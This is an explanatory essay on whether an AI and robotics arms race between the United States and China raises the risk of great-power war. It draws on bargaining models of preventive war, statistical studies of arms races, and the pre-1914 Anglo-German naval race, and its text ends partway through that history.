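# Whether an arms race in AI and robotics makes war between great powers more likely

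## The argument that a lead provokes and the laggard attacks

In an arms race, two or more rival states build up military power quickly, each in response to the other. Familiar cases are the battleship programmes before 1914 and the nuclear build-up of the Cold War. Many politicians and analysts now say the United States and China are in such a race over artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics. It covers the software that plans operations, finds targets or steers weapons, the drones and other unmanned machines that run it, and the factories that build them.

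An old worry about arms races is that they end in war. For AI and robotics the worry often takes a specific form: a state that gains a clear lead in producing and controlling such weapons alarms its rivals, and a rival that is falling behind may attack before the gap becomes hopeless. Step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. One state pulls ahead in making and controlling AI and robotic weapons.
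2. Its rivals expect that, once the lead is large enough, they will have to give way in every serious dispute, whether or not the leader ever attacks them.
3. They arm in reply. A rival that cannot keep pace sees its chances in a war shrink from year to year.
4. The leader may promise restraint, but nobody can hold it to the promise once it is stronger, so the promise is worth little now.
5. The rival that is losing ground compares a war today with a peace on worse terms later, and may prefer the war.

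Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, make a version of this argument about the United States and China. They expect a race to create uncertainty about the balance of power and fear that it is shifting, and note that states with such fears have gone to war before. They also have doubts, partly because both countries have nuclear weapons. The argument depends mostly on steps 4 and 5, which come from a general theory of war and are not specific to robots.

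### The terms

The American political scientist Samuel Huntington offered one of the first definitions of an arms race. According to a study of Greece and Turkey by Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou, he counted only competitive peacetime build-ups that grew out of conflicting purposes and mutual fear. The peacetime condition excludes states that try to out-produce each other during a war. Huntington also separated races in numbers from races in quality, which is useful here because better AI is mostly a matter of quality and a drone factory mostly a matter of numbers. The definition also depends on motive, since two states may raise their military spending in the same years because each has other enemies or because a new technology forces everyone to re-equip. Nioutsikos and colleagues call that a mutual military build-up until someone shows that the two were arming against each other.

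A race can begin without anyone planning an attack. In the security dilemma, what one state does to protect itself makes others less safe, so they arm in turn. How bad this gets depends partly on the offence–defence balance, which is how easy or expensive it is to attack compared with defending, using the weapons available. If defending is cheap, a state can make itself fairly safe without frightening its neighbours. The idea is intuitive but hard to apply. Nioutsikos and colleagues remark that the debate about it has lost much of its appeal because nobody has found a good way to class a weapon as offensive or defensive, and a small drone that spots tanks for artillery is no easier to class than earlier weapons were.

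A preventive war is one that a state starts now to avoid fighting or bargaining later from a weaker position. A pre-emptive attack is a first blow by a state that believes its enemy is about to attack. The political scientist Jack Levy writes in *Preventive War* that leaders who pre-empt do not want a war but think they have no choice, while leaders who choose preventive war want one soon because they fear a worse one later. People often confuse the two. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, for example, warns of "pre-emptive war" before one state reaches superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), but its reasoning is mainly preventive.

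One more pair needs separating. First-mover advantage is the gain from developing or fielding a technology before a rival does. First-strike advantage is the gain from attacking first instead of waiting for the rival's attack. A country might profit enormously from having the first reliable software for drone swarms and gain nothing at all by opening fire first. The argument about leads and laggards needs a first-mover advantage, or else a lead would frighten nobody. It does not need a first-strike advantage. (Levy, like a number of writers on war, says "first-mover advantages" when he means the gain from the first blow.)

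### War as a failed bargain

The standard account of why step 4 matters comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon points out that a war ends in some settlement, and that both sides would have done better to accept the same settlement at the outset and keep the lives and money that the fighting consumed. An explanation of a war therefore has to show what stopped the two sides from making a deal, as well as that a state expected to gain from fighting.

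Fearon gives the example of two players who must divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth $50 minus $20, or $30, to each player, and both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. In general, if state A wins with probability p and the two sides' costs are c_A and c_B, measured as shares of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − c_A and p + c_B. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so a more costly war leaves more room for a deal.

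The result weakens the usual argument about arms races. The security dilemma explains why two states arm and grow suspicious, but Fearon points out that it does not by itself explain why they fail to agree on a split that both prefer to fighting. He sees two serious possible explanations for that failure.

One reason bargaining can fail is private information. If both players are sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 will satisfy both. Talking may not help, because each has a reason to bluff. In 1904 Japan knew better than Russia how well the Japanese army would fight. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its army, and Japan would have spoiled its plan by explaining how it meant to win. AI may make such misjudgements more common, if Rendall and colleagues are right that it is harder to count than planes and missiles. But error and bluff can cause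 war even between states whose relative strength is not changing.

The other candidate is the commitment problem, in which both sides agree about their strength but cannot settle because one of them would break the deal later. Fearon's simplest case is two gunslingers with no sheriff to stop them. Each would rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. First-strike advantage works the same way between states. Suppose in the $100 example that whoever attacks first wins 80 per cent of the time. Attacking is then worth $60 to either side, and no split gives both of them $60. If the first attacker wins only 60 per cent of the time, attacking is worth $40, and some splits give both sides more than that. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage large enough to rule out every deal has ever started a war. He thinks it more plausible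 that first-strike advantages narrow the range of workable deals and so make other disputes harder to settle.

The argument about AI depends on the kind of commitment problem that can lead to preventive war. A rising state cannot guarantee that it won't use its future strength, so its rival may not believe a promise it makes today.

### The commitment problem in numbers

In an example that uses Fearon's set-up with invented numbers, two states dispute control of a strait worth 1 a year. Both value each year's benefits at nine tenths of the previous year's (a discount factor of 0.9), so holding the strait forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. A war costs the declining state 2, and the winner keeps the strait for good.

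Suppose the declining state's chance of winning a war is 0.6 today and 0.3 from next year onward. If it fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4. If it keeps the peace, the rising state can give it at most the entire prize this year, worth 1. From next year, the rising state will concede only enough to keep the declining state from fighting. Fighting then would bring the declining state 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1, which is worth 0.9 today. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.9, less than the 4 it can expect from war, so the declining state attacks.

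Both states would be better off than in a war if the declining state received 0.45 of the prize every year. That share would be worth 4.5 to the declining state, more than war, and would leave the rising state with 5.5, compared with 4 minus its losses from fighting if war came today. Next year, however, the rising state could cut the share to 0.1, and the declining state would have no better option than to accept. Both governments can foresee this. Fearon stresses that the declining state fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept, though it never expects to be attacked.

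Suppose instead that the chance of winning falls only to 0.55. War today is still worth 4. War next year would be worth 3.5, or 3.15 seen from today, and peace is worth as much as 4.15, so the declining state does not attack. With these numbers the dividing line is about 0.53, so a drop of seven percentage points in a single year is enough to make attacking the better choice.

The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to the same 0.3, but over six years, by 0.05 each year. The rising state can then compensate it for each year's loss out of that year's prize, handing over 0.85 of the prize in the first year and 0.6 in the sixth, so the declining state never gains by attacking. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that, in general, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within one period is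 larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. In Powell's model, war destroys a fraction d of the prize, and sufficiently patient states fight if Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the drop in the declining state's chance of winning. A drop of a little over 11 percentage points is enough if war would destroy a tenth of the prize, but no drop is enough if it would destroy half.

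A higher cost of war can also preserve peace in the example. If the declining state's chance of winning still falls from 0.6 to 0.3 but war costs 6 instead of 2, fighting now brings it 6 − 6 = 0. Peace brings up to 1 this year and, at worst, nothing afterwards, so peace is better. With these payoffs, the declining state attacks at any cost below 5. A war between nuclear powers would probably cost far more than that if each could still retaliate after an attack. (Fearon's printed condition for war is δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, c_B is the declining state's cost of war and δ is the discount factor. It gives the wrong answer here because it holds only if the rising state's later demand is below the whole prize. At a cost of 6, the formula puts that demand at an impossible 1.3 times the prize.)

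Powell adds a route to war that requires no shift in power, which is the yearly cost of deterrence. If a prize is worth 10, a state that holds half of it has 5. If the state must spend 0.3 a year forever to deter its rival, it is left with 2. A war that it has an even chance of winning, at a cost of 2, is worth 3 and ends the need for that spending. An arms race that keeps raising the cost of deterrence could therefore make war attractive to a state even when the balance of power is steady.

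### A laggard is not always a declining state

In this theory, the state that may attack is the declining one, which expects to be relatively weaker later than it is now. It may be a laggard falling further behind or a leader about to be caught, so it doesn't matter who is ahead today. In the main example, the attacker is the stronger state, with a 0.6 chance of winning.

A laggard that is catching up should wait. If the numbers are reversed, so that a state's chance of winning is 0.3 today and 0.6 next year, war now is worth 1. The option of fighting next year is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, even if the state gets nothing this year. The popular version of the argument, in which the laggard attacks because it is behind, is therefore incomplete and in some cases wrong about which state is more likely to attack. If China trails the United States in AI but is closing the gap, the theory implies that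 the United States has the stronger reason to attack.

A laggard that is falling further behind has a motive to attack, but it also needs a tolerable chance of winning. If the stakes are worth 10, war costs 2, and the laggard's chance of winning will drop from 0.4 to 0.1, then fighting now brings an expected 2 and peace at most 1. The laggard therefore attacks, even though it will probably lose. If its chance starts at 0.25 instead, war brings only 0.5, so it accepts its decline. With these costs, a state whose chance is 0.3 or lower never gains by attacking, however bleak its future. This fits Levy's reading of the historical record. He writes that weaker states rarely launch preventive wars against stronger ones whose advantage is growing, though he names Japan in 1941 as an important exception.

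A state that leads in current strength may still consider attacking if it expects to fall behind, as Greece did before the First World War. Greece had beaten the Ottoman fleet in the First Balkan War, and the Ottoman government responded by ordering two dreadnoughts, the most powerful battleships of the day. Greece ordered ships of its own, but they would arrive later, and that delay frightened Athens. According to Nioutsikos and colleagues, Prime Minister Eleftherios Venizelos and Ioannis Metaxas of the general staff began to seriously explore an attack on the Ottoman Empire. They stopped only when the world war broke out and Britain seized the finished Ottoman ships for its own fleet.

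Levy lists other conditions that should strengthen or weaken the motive to attack. A shift in power that looks permanent is more dangerous than one that looks temporary; in the mid-1930s Britain expected Germany's gains to be temporary, and Levy considers this the critical reason for appeasement. A rapid shift leaves less time to rearm, find allies or reach a settlement. A jump across a threshold causes more alarm than steady growth, as with the Iraqi nuclear reactor that Israel bombed in 1981. Levy also draws on Dale Copeland, who argues that a declining state is more likely to strike when only two great powers matter, because it can find fewer allies to deter the rising state and has less to fear from third parties if the war weakens it. This supports the argument that the laggard attacks, if the AI race is really between two countries.

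Levy leaves open the question of which kinds of decline frighten governments most, and nobody has worked out the answer. This makes the theory hard to apply to AI. Germany in 1914 worried about the army Russia would have by 1917, while Japan in 1941 worried about resources and American industry. In the 1930s France focused on German divisions and Britain on German bombers. Fearon and Powell write simply of "power". A state can lead in AI models and drones but lag in chips, and the theory does not specify which of these its leaders should count when they judge whether their country is in decline.

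### Stocks and production

For robotic weapons, the most important distinction is between how many a state has and how many it can make. A state has a production lead if it can make and replace weapons faster than its rival, even if it has fewer today. Suppose state A has 120 weapons and makes 5 a month, state B has 80 and makes 20, and each loses 15 a month once they fight. A starts with more, but its stock shrinks by 10 a month while B's grows by 5.

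| Months of war | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 80 |
| 1 | 110 | 85 |
| 2 | 100 | 90 |
| 3 | 90 | 95 |
| 6 | 60 | 110 |
| 12 | 0 | 140 |

A's lead of 40 shrinks by 15 a month and is gone after about 2.7 months. Because the losses are equal, the lead would vanish just as fast if both kept building in peacetime. A leads in stocks but lags in production, so it is the declining state. Its best chance is an early, short war. B should try to delay war and, if war comes anyway, prolong it.

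B's production lead could make A more or less likely to attack, depending on how long A thinks the war will last. If A's generals believe they can win in two months, the lead is a reason to attack soon, but if they expect a year of fighting, it is a reason not to start, because A will have nothing left at the end. The example also shows why factories would be early targets. If A's opening attack cut B's output from 20 to 10, A would stay ahead for eight months instead of 2.7, though it would still run out first. The example assumes constant losses, but in a real war the larger force usually does more damage and suffers less, which would improve A's odds of a quick win.

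### Objections and what would count against the argument

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, accepts that commitment problems could cause wars but doubts that they cause many. If a state fights because its rival cannot promise restraint, he asks why it would ever stop. If a declining state attacks and cripples a rising one, the attacker becomes the state that is growing stronger and cannot commit to restraint. If some settlement does end the war, rational states should have been able to find a similar one before it began. Fearon avoids this problem by assuming that the winner gets its way permanently. That assumption is doubtful for mass-produced weapons, and Levy makes the related practical point that a preventive strike may not be worth the risk if the target can rebuild within a few years.

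Gartzke also suggests that the rising state could pay in advance, in forms that the other side consumes at once or that are hard to take back. In the example above, a one-off payment of slightly more than 2.1 from the rising state's other wealth would close the gap between war and peace, and would leave it better off than fighting would. Fearon mentions the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. But twice the yearly value of the whole prize is a lot to ask of a government that expects to be stronger in twelve months. A better way to hold states to their promises would help more. Rendall and colleagues mention that very capable AI might allow states to make binding commitments, which would weaken step 4.

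Gartzke's last objection is that preventive wars would tend to be fights to the finish, and that states which expect this will nearly always back away. The case where war costs 6 illustrates the same point. The argument therefore has to be about a war that somebody expects to be able to bear.

The historical evidence for this argument is mixed, even when read favorably. Schweller's *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) observes that power shifts have only sometimes led to war, although the strict logic of power politics implies that a declining dominant state should strike its challenger. Schweller uses regime type to explain why some shifts lead to war and others don't, and holds that no democracy has ever started a preventive war. Levy finds that claim too strong, but after decades of work on the subject, he can think of no case in which the preventive motive alone was enough to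 cause a war.

Large leads that pass without war count against the argument only under certain conditions. The United States overtook Britain at the end of the nineteenth century, and Britain did not fight. The theory predicts this if war would have harmed Britain more than its decline did. Better evidence against the theory would be a case in which a state was declining steeply and a war looked winnable with bearable losses, yet the state did not attack. A laggard that was merely behind and did not attack is evidence against only the popular version of the argument.

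The strongest evidence against this argument is wars started by states that are gaining power relative to their rivals, since by its logic they should have waited. If such states attack about as often as declining ones do, then the main cause is greed, misjudgement or some quarrel unconnected with the arms race. Classifying the cases requires care with motives, because leaders can also use "better now than later" to win public support. Levy notes that American leaders used popular fears of an Iraqi nuclear weapon as a main rationale for war in 1991 and again in 2003.

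## What studies of many arms races find about war

In an essay first published in 1958, Huntington asked when an arms race is a prelude to war and when it is a substitute for one. Since the late 1970s, political scientists have tried to answer this by comparing how often disputes between states became wars when they followed an arms race and when they didn't. This is simpler than a case study, which is needed to find out why a government went to war. Their estimates of the effect have ranged from enormous to almost zero.

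### Four counts

The argument intensified after *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), in which Wallace studied 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each power, Wallace fitted a smooth curve to its military spending, took the rate of increase before the dispute, and multiplied the two sides' rates together. A high product was supposed to indicate that both sides were arming fast. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race by this measure, 23 became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

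That gap is suspiciously large, and Diehl (1983), in a paper also titled *Arms Races and Escalation*, could not reproduce it with major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970. One problem was that Wallace multiplied the two states' growth rates in spending. The product is 100 whether one state's spending grows by 25 per cent and the other's by 4 or both grow by 10, so a rapid buildup by one state could count as an arms race. Diehl instead required both states to raise spending by about 8 per cent a year over the three years before the dispute. The other problem was that Wallace split the world wars into pairs of countries, so he could count a single war several times as support for his thesis. He also included some pairs that only began fighting each other once the war was well under way, such as the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945. The two world wars supplied most of his 23 cases. In Diehl's count,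 3 of 13 disputes after an arms race became wars, compared with 9 of the 73 others.

In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample then reran the comparison with several measures of an arms race and several lists of disputes. The table gives one of her results, which applies Diehl's measure to a longer list of major-power disputes. The last row comes from newer data on confrontations between rival states, where "war" means at least 1,000 deaths between the two. The measure of a mutual build-up in that data is still provisional.

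| Count | Disputes after a race | Became wars | Other disputes | Became wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 28 | 23 (82%) | 71 | 3 (4%) |
| Diehl | 13 | 3 (23%) | 73 | 9 (12%) |
| Sample | 53 | 14 (26%) | 204 | 17 (8%) |
| Rival states, newer data | 95 | 20 (21%) | 2,229 | 180 (8%) |

The usual test for such a table, the chi-squared test, compares the actual counts with the counts expected if arms races made no difference. In Sample's table, 31 of 257 disputes became wars. At that rate, the 53 disputes that followed an arms race would have led to about 6.4 wars, but they led to 14. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3 times in 10,000 if the disputes were independent of each other. That is doubtful, because one crisis can draw in several pairs of states.

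Diehl's table is weaker evidence against a link than it looks. If there were no link, 1.8 of his 13 races should have ended in war, and 3 did, so his conclusion depends on a difference of roughly one war. At Sample's rate of 26 per cent, 3.4 of the 13 would have ended in war, which is about what Diehl found. Thirteen races are too few to distinguish a threefold increase in risk from no increase.

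Sample also found that dropping the disputed pairs from the world wars did not change her results much. Many of the disputes that Wallace and Diehl had both recorded as arms races without a war were followed by war between the same countries within five years. This supports the view that arms races are dangerous, although a fair comparison also has to count wars within five years of the disputes without a race.

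Wallace's percentages were far too high, but later counts still show a loose association between arms races and war. In Sample's table, about three quarters of the disputes that followed a race did not become wars, and more than half of the wars came without a race. In the newer data, nine in ten wars came without one. Sample later found that the link held before 1945 and disappeared afterwards, possibly because of nuclear weapons. The post-1945 result matters more for a forecast about two nuclear powers than the average over two centuries.

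### The disputes that never happened

All of these counts include only disputes that occurred, which biases them against finding deterrence. If an arms race deters by frightening both sides into caution, it succeeds when no dispute breaks out, and those cases are missing from the data.

Counting wars per dispute could be badly misleading. Suppose 100 pairs of rivals race and have 10 disputes, 3 of which become wars, while 100 other pairs don't race and have 50 disputes, 5 of which become wars. Racing looks three times as dangerous per dispute, because 30 per cent of the racing pairs' disputes become wars, compared with 10 per cent for the other pairs. But the two groups are the same size, and the racing pairs fight fewer wars, 3 instead of 5.

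Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, identified arms races whether or not a dispute followed. They studied strategic rivals, meaning pairs of states that regard each other as threatening competitors, from 1816 to 1993. Rivals in an arms race had more disputes and more wars than other rivals, whereas they should have had fewer disputes if arms races deterred. When the researchers modelled the outbreak of a dispute separately from its growth into war, they again found no sign that arms races deter.

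This is the best evidence in the older literature that arms races do not keep the peace. It is weaker evidence that they cause wars, because rivals who are about to fight have good reason to arm, and a list of rivals still includes both bitter enemies and mild ones.

### Why correlation cannot settle it

States arm because they expect war, so arming and war would be associated even if weapons did not influence the decision to fight.

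Suppose that 30 per cent of disputes between bitter rivals and 5 per cent of disputes between mild rivals become wars, regardless of what weapons either side builds. Suppose also that there are 100 disputes of each kind, and that an arms race came before 80 of the disputes between bitter rivals and 20 of those between mild rivals. The 100 disputes that followed a race would then lead to 24 + 1 = 25 wars, and the other 100 would lead to 6 + 4 = 10. This result is close to Sample's table, even though weapons have no effect on the chance of war in this example.

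Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) made this objection to Sample's first article in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*. They wanted tests that could distinguish direct, indirect and spurious links, consider more than one explanatory factor, include minor powers, and rely less on spending figures. Sample (1998) accepted most of this in *Furthering the Investigation into the Effects of Arms Buildups*. *Just Part of the Game?* (Rider, Findley and Diehl, 2011) followed the advice. It places arms races inside long rivalries and finds that their connection with war depends on that setting. This is consistent with the race being partly a symptom of the rivalry, but racing could still make a bad rivalry worse.

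The same difficulty affects the argument that declining states attack. If a declining state's leaders decide on war two years in advance, they will spend those two years arming, and their rival will probably arm in response. In the data this would look like an arms race that caused a war, even though the decision for war came first.

### Military spending in 161 countries

A newer economics study, *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025), mildly supports deterrence. It is a working paper and has not been peer reviewed. Benmelech and Monteiro combine data on military spending and armed conflict in 161 countries over 75 years. They count a country as in conflict if it takes part in fighting that kills at least 25 people in battle that year.

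They compare each country with itself in other years, which removes the effect of fixed features such as a hostile neighbour. They also subtract whatever changed for all countries in the same year and account for whether the country was already in conflict the year before. Without these controls, a 12 per cent rise in spending, the average size of a year-to-year change, is associated with a risk of conflict 1.9 per cent above the average. With the controls, the figure falls to 0.18 per cent, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Ten years later the risk is about 2 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, and it is still lower after twenty.

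Benmelech and Monteiro acknowledge that their estimates do not by themselves separate cause from effect. They argue that governments spend more when they foresee a war, which makes military spending look more dangerous than it is. The estimates are therefore an upper bound, and if even the upper bound is zero or negative, the true effect is unlikely to be positive. This argument works only if no other error makes spending look less dangerous than it is.

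The fall in conflict ten years after high military spending could reflect the passing of a threat rather than the effect of the weapons. Because the method compares each year with the country's own average, high spending will often mark an unusually threatening period. Such periods tend to pass, so the country may later have fewer conflicts simply because its situation has returned to normal. Benmelech and Monteiro calculate that hidden factors would need to be about 1.5 to 2 times as influential as the ones they measured to explain their long-run result. This is somewhat reassuring, but a government's private sense of danger could be that influential, and nobody has measured it.

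The larger limit is that most of the conflict counted is with rebels and other non-state groups. Countries in the data spent 24 per cent of years in such conflicts and only 3 per cent in conflicts with other states. The long-run decline comes entirely from conflicts with non-state groups, and the country-level data show no discernible effect on conflict between states.

Benmelech and Monteiro also look at pairs of countries, which is closer to an arms race. An 11 per cent rise in a pair's joint spending is associated with about 5 per cent less conflict ten years later, if "conflict" includes backing the other side's enemies. They find no significant effect on direct fighting between the two countries at any time horizon, though they have only 40 such conflicts in their data. They write in their abstract that higher spending "causes a decrease in bilateral interstate conflict", which is a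 stronger claim than their results for direct war support.

The pair analysis measures arming by the two states' joint spending, which can rise by the same amount whether both arm or only one does, so it doesn't show who is ahead. The main analysis also leaves out pairs that never came into conflict, on the ground that Nigeria and Chile, for example, were never going to fight. This excludes any pair that armed heavily and stayed at peace throughout, which would be the most successful kind of deterrence. When the analysis includes all pairs, the effect is no longer significant.

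Benmelech and Monteiro's null result covers the full period, but when they use only the data up to a given year, the short-run effect of military spending on conflict is positive for every cut-off until 1997. They allow that arming may really have raised the risk of conflict in that period. The estimate had been falling gradually since the 1970s, as civil wars became a larger share of all conflicts. The null result may therefore reflect a change in the kinds of war as much as any harmlessness of weapons.

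### When a race ends in deterrence and when in attack

The statistics don't explain why some races end without war. Formal models can show what the answer might depend on. Intriligator and Brito argued from one such model that some arms races lead to peace and some disarming races to war, but *Arms Races and War Initiation* traces that result to questionable assumptions about nuclear attack. Fearon's draft paper *Arming and Arms Races* (2011) offers a more general model. In each round, two states decide whether to build one more weapon, see what the other built, and then decide whether to attack. Weapons accumulate, and the winner of a war takes over the loser.

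In the simplest version, an attacker wins if it has at least m times as many weapons as the defender. If m is 1.5 and both states have 2 weapons, either could reach a winning ratio of 3 to 2 by building one more while the other pauses, so both keep building. At 3 each, one extra weapon gives a ratio of only 4 to 3, which is too low to win, so the race stops. In general, each state stops at the smallest whole number of weapons above 1/(m − 1). They stop at one weapon each if an attacker needs three times as many weapons as the defender, and at eleven each if it needs only 10 per cent more.

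In this version the race itself is safe, though failing to keep up would be dangerous. War can still come at the start if the states foresee that reaching a stable level of arms will cost more than it is worth. Fearon shows this in a version where the chance of winning varies smoothly with the number of weapons, so that a state with x weapons beats one with y with probability xⁿ/(xⁿ + yⁿ). The larger n is, the more a small advantage matters. With 4 weapons against 3, the stronger side wins 57 per cent of the time if n is 1 and 64 per cent if n is 2. In his main example, raising n from 1 to 2 doubles the stable level from 3 weapons each to 6, and two unarmed states would then rather fight at even odds than pay for the race.

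The length of a round represents the time in which one state can build weapons without the other noticing or reacting. If factories get faster or weapons get harder to count, both sides therefore need larger arsenals before they can feel safe, just as they would with a bigger jump.

The case where one state builds weapons faster than its rival is the most relevant to robot production, though Fearon calls his analysis of it preliminary. The faster state builds r weapons for each one its rival builds, and β is what it would gain by conquering the rival, as a share of its own income and after allowing for the cost of war. It attacks at once if rⁿ is greater than 1/β. With n at 1 and β at 0.8, a production lead of more than 25 per cent is enough. If war is so costly that β is only 0.1, the state would need to build more than ten times as fast as its rival.

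Below that threshold, both states build for a while and then reach a point where neither can predict whether the other will keep building. If the slower state were certain to build, the faster one would stop to save money. The slower state would then have no need to build, which would tempt the faster one to build again. In the model, the states therefore choose at random. Fearon interprets this as each government acting on preferences its rival cannot see. War becomes possible if the faster state builds while the slower one takes the risk of pausing.

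Fearon gives the chance of war only for a related case, in which one state wants conquest and the other wants only security. In his five examples, the total chance of war is between 0.2 and 1.5 per cent, because the second state nearly always arms in time and the first gives up. If both build in the same round, which is rare, the chance of war from that point on is between about 2 and 46 per cent. Such a race is usually harmless but can become much more dangerous if it continues.

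In this model the state that builds faster attacks, contrary to the argument that a state that is falling behind attacks out of fear. This is because both states begin with nothing, so the faster builder has the better odds from the first round and the slower one has no earlier advantage to lose. If the slower builder began with the larger stock, it would be the declining state and would have a motive to strike early.

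In Fearon's model, war at the outset is more likely when attacking is easy, but *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) argues that war was less frequent when offensive advantages were greater. Wars in Europe were more common and on average bloodier before the French Revolution, when defence had the advantage, than in the century after it.

### What this means for the United States and China

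Sample's 26 per cent is a rate per dispute, not the chance that the race between the United States and China ends in war. It excludes races that never led to a serious dispute and counts a race once for each dispute it produced. The tables also contain fewer independent cases than they appear to. Fearon notes that such studies typically find only 20 to 30 arms races involving major powers between 1816 and the end of the Cold War. Several of those ended in the same two world wars.

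The ratio between the two rates is a little more useful. In Sample's table, disputes after a race became wars about three times as often as others. If a serious US–China dispute had a 1 per cent chance of becoming a war without a race (an invented figure), the same ratio would make it about 3 per cent with one. That assumes the race caused the whole difference and that a pattern from before 1945 applies to two nuclear powers. There is good reason to doubt both assumptions. The studies still make it reasonable to treat an arms race as a warning sign and to worry more about a crisis that happens during one, though nobody knows how much more.

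Military budgets may also be a poor measure of a race in AI and robotics. Much of what would decide it, such as chips, AI models and robot factories, comes from commercial companies and does not appear in a defence budget. Two countries could transform their ability to make weapons while their military spending grew too slowly to meet Diehl's threshold.

The published counts do not test the claim that the state falling behind attacks, because they record only whether two states were arming and whether war followed. A test would need to record which state in each pair was losing ground, how fast, whether it could out-produce its rival in a long war, and which state started the fighting.

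## The naval and land arms races before 1914

Germany took part in two arms races before the First World War, one at sea against Britain and one on land against France and Russia. At sea it was behind throughout, and it cut back its effort without attacking. On land it considered itself strong in 1914 but expected to be much weaker by about 1917, and it went to war. The two cases are unusually easy to compare because the same emperor and parliament made the decisions in both races, and the army and navy competed for the same money.

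### Tirpitz's fleet

In 1898 and 1900 the German parliament passed navy laws that committed the country to a large battle fleet. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, head of the Imperial Naval Office, designed the laws. According to Bönker, in 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), he aimed for two German capital ships (the largest warships) for every three British ones. Under his "risk theory", a fleet of that size could do so much damage, even in defeat, that Britain would rather accept Germany as an equal world power than fight it. The Naval Office saw no cheaper way to threaten Britain. In a draft memorandum, published in German History in Documents and Images as *The "Risk Fleet"* (1900), it explained that Germany could not attack British trade because Britain had far more bases and ships overseas.

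Under the plan, the German fleet would for some years be big enough to alarm Britain but too small to defend itself. Tirpitz called these years the "danger zone". Germans remembered that in 1807 the British had bombarded Copenhagen and seized the Danish fleet. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow eventually asked Tirpitz whether Britain might attack before the German navy grew too strong. The fear had some basis, since Admiral John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, suggested such an attack to King Edward VII, who rejected it.

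In these early years Britain led and had reason to fear decline, so Britain was the side with a motive for preventive war. But it started from a strong position. Brose, in 1914-1918-online's *Arms race prior to 1914, armament policy*, counts 39 modern British battleships built or under way in 1904 against 24 German ones, and Britain spent £36.8 million on its navy that year against Germany's £10.7 million. In *England and the German Fleet*, part of his memoirs, Tirpitz (1920) recalled that the British at first thought Germany lacked the money and technical skill to build a first-class fleet. By the time they took the threat seriously, they could respond by building more ships, which was safer than a surprise attack.

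### How Britain outbuilt Germany

In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, which had ten 12-inch guns where earlier battleships usually had four, and steam turbines that made it about three knots faster. It made every older battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, and so wiped out much of the British lead. Germany responded with new navy laws in 1906 and 1908, the second of which raised the building rate to four capital ships a year. The table adds up History Learning Site's yearly figures for dreadnought battleships, which appear to be counted by date of launch.

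| Year | Britain, total | Germany, total | Germany as a share of Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1907 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 1908 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 1909 | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| 1910 | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| 1911 | 16 | 11 | 69% |
| 1912 | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| 1913 | 26 | 16 | 62% |
| 1914 | 29 | 17 | 59% |

The table leaves out battle cruisers, which had similar guns but less armour and more speed. Britain had launched three by the end of 1907, when Germany had none. The British panic of 1909 was still understandable, because Germany had gone from no dreadnoughts to seven in two years and many people in Britain suspected that it was secretly building even faster. Parliament funded eight capital ships in a single year's programme, and Britain launched most of them in 1910 and 1911. By then Germany's share had started to fall, and it dropped below Tirpitz's two thirds in 1913.

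Money mattered more than shipyards in deciding the naval race. The British government could tax incomes and wealth, and in 1909 it raised those taxes even though doing so caused a constitutional crisis. The German national government had to rely on taxes on consumption until 1913, and according to Brose it borrowed the money for half of its new dreadnoughts. Germany also had a large army to pay for, so although it spent more on defence than Britain in 1913 (£101.8 million against £77.1 million), it spent less than half as much on its navy (£23.8 million against £48.8 million).

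German shipbuilding spending had more than doubled since the early 1900s, while Britain's had risen by 38 per cent, but the ratio of German to British ships hardly changed. In 1904 Germany had 62 per cent as many modern battleships as Britain. In 1914, by Bönker's count, it had 26 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service or under construction to Britain's 45, or 58 per cent.

Britain and Germany tried several times to negotiate. In 1909 Germany offered to slow its building if Britain first promised to stay neutral in a European war, but Britain wanted the slowdown first and would not promise neutrality at all. Richard Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin in 1912 and returned without an agreement. The obstacle resembled a commitment problem. A neutral Britain would have had to watch Germany defeat France and Russia, and would then have faced a Germany free to put all its money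 into ships, with only a German promise for protection.

### The laggard that turned away

In the winter of 1911–12 Germany shifted spending from dreadnoughts to the army, according to Stevenson (2016) in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*. A crisis over Morocco in 1911 had ended badly for Germany, and some of its leaders concluded that the fleet was useless for putting pressure on other countries and that a bigger army might work better. A 1912 navy law still set an ambitious target of 41 battleships (History of War, *German Battleship Classes of the First World War*), but shipbuilding budgets fell by 15 per cent after 1911.

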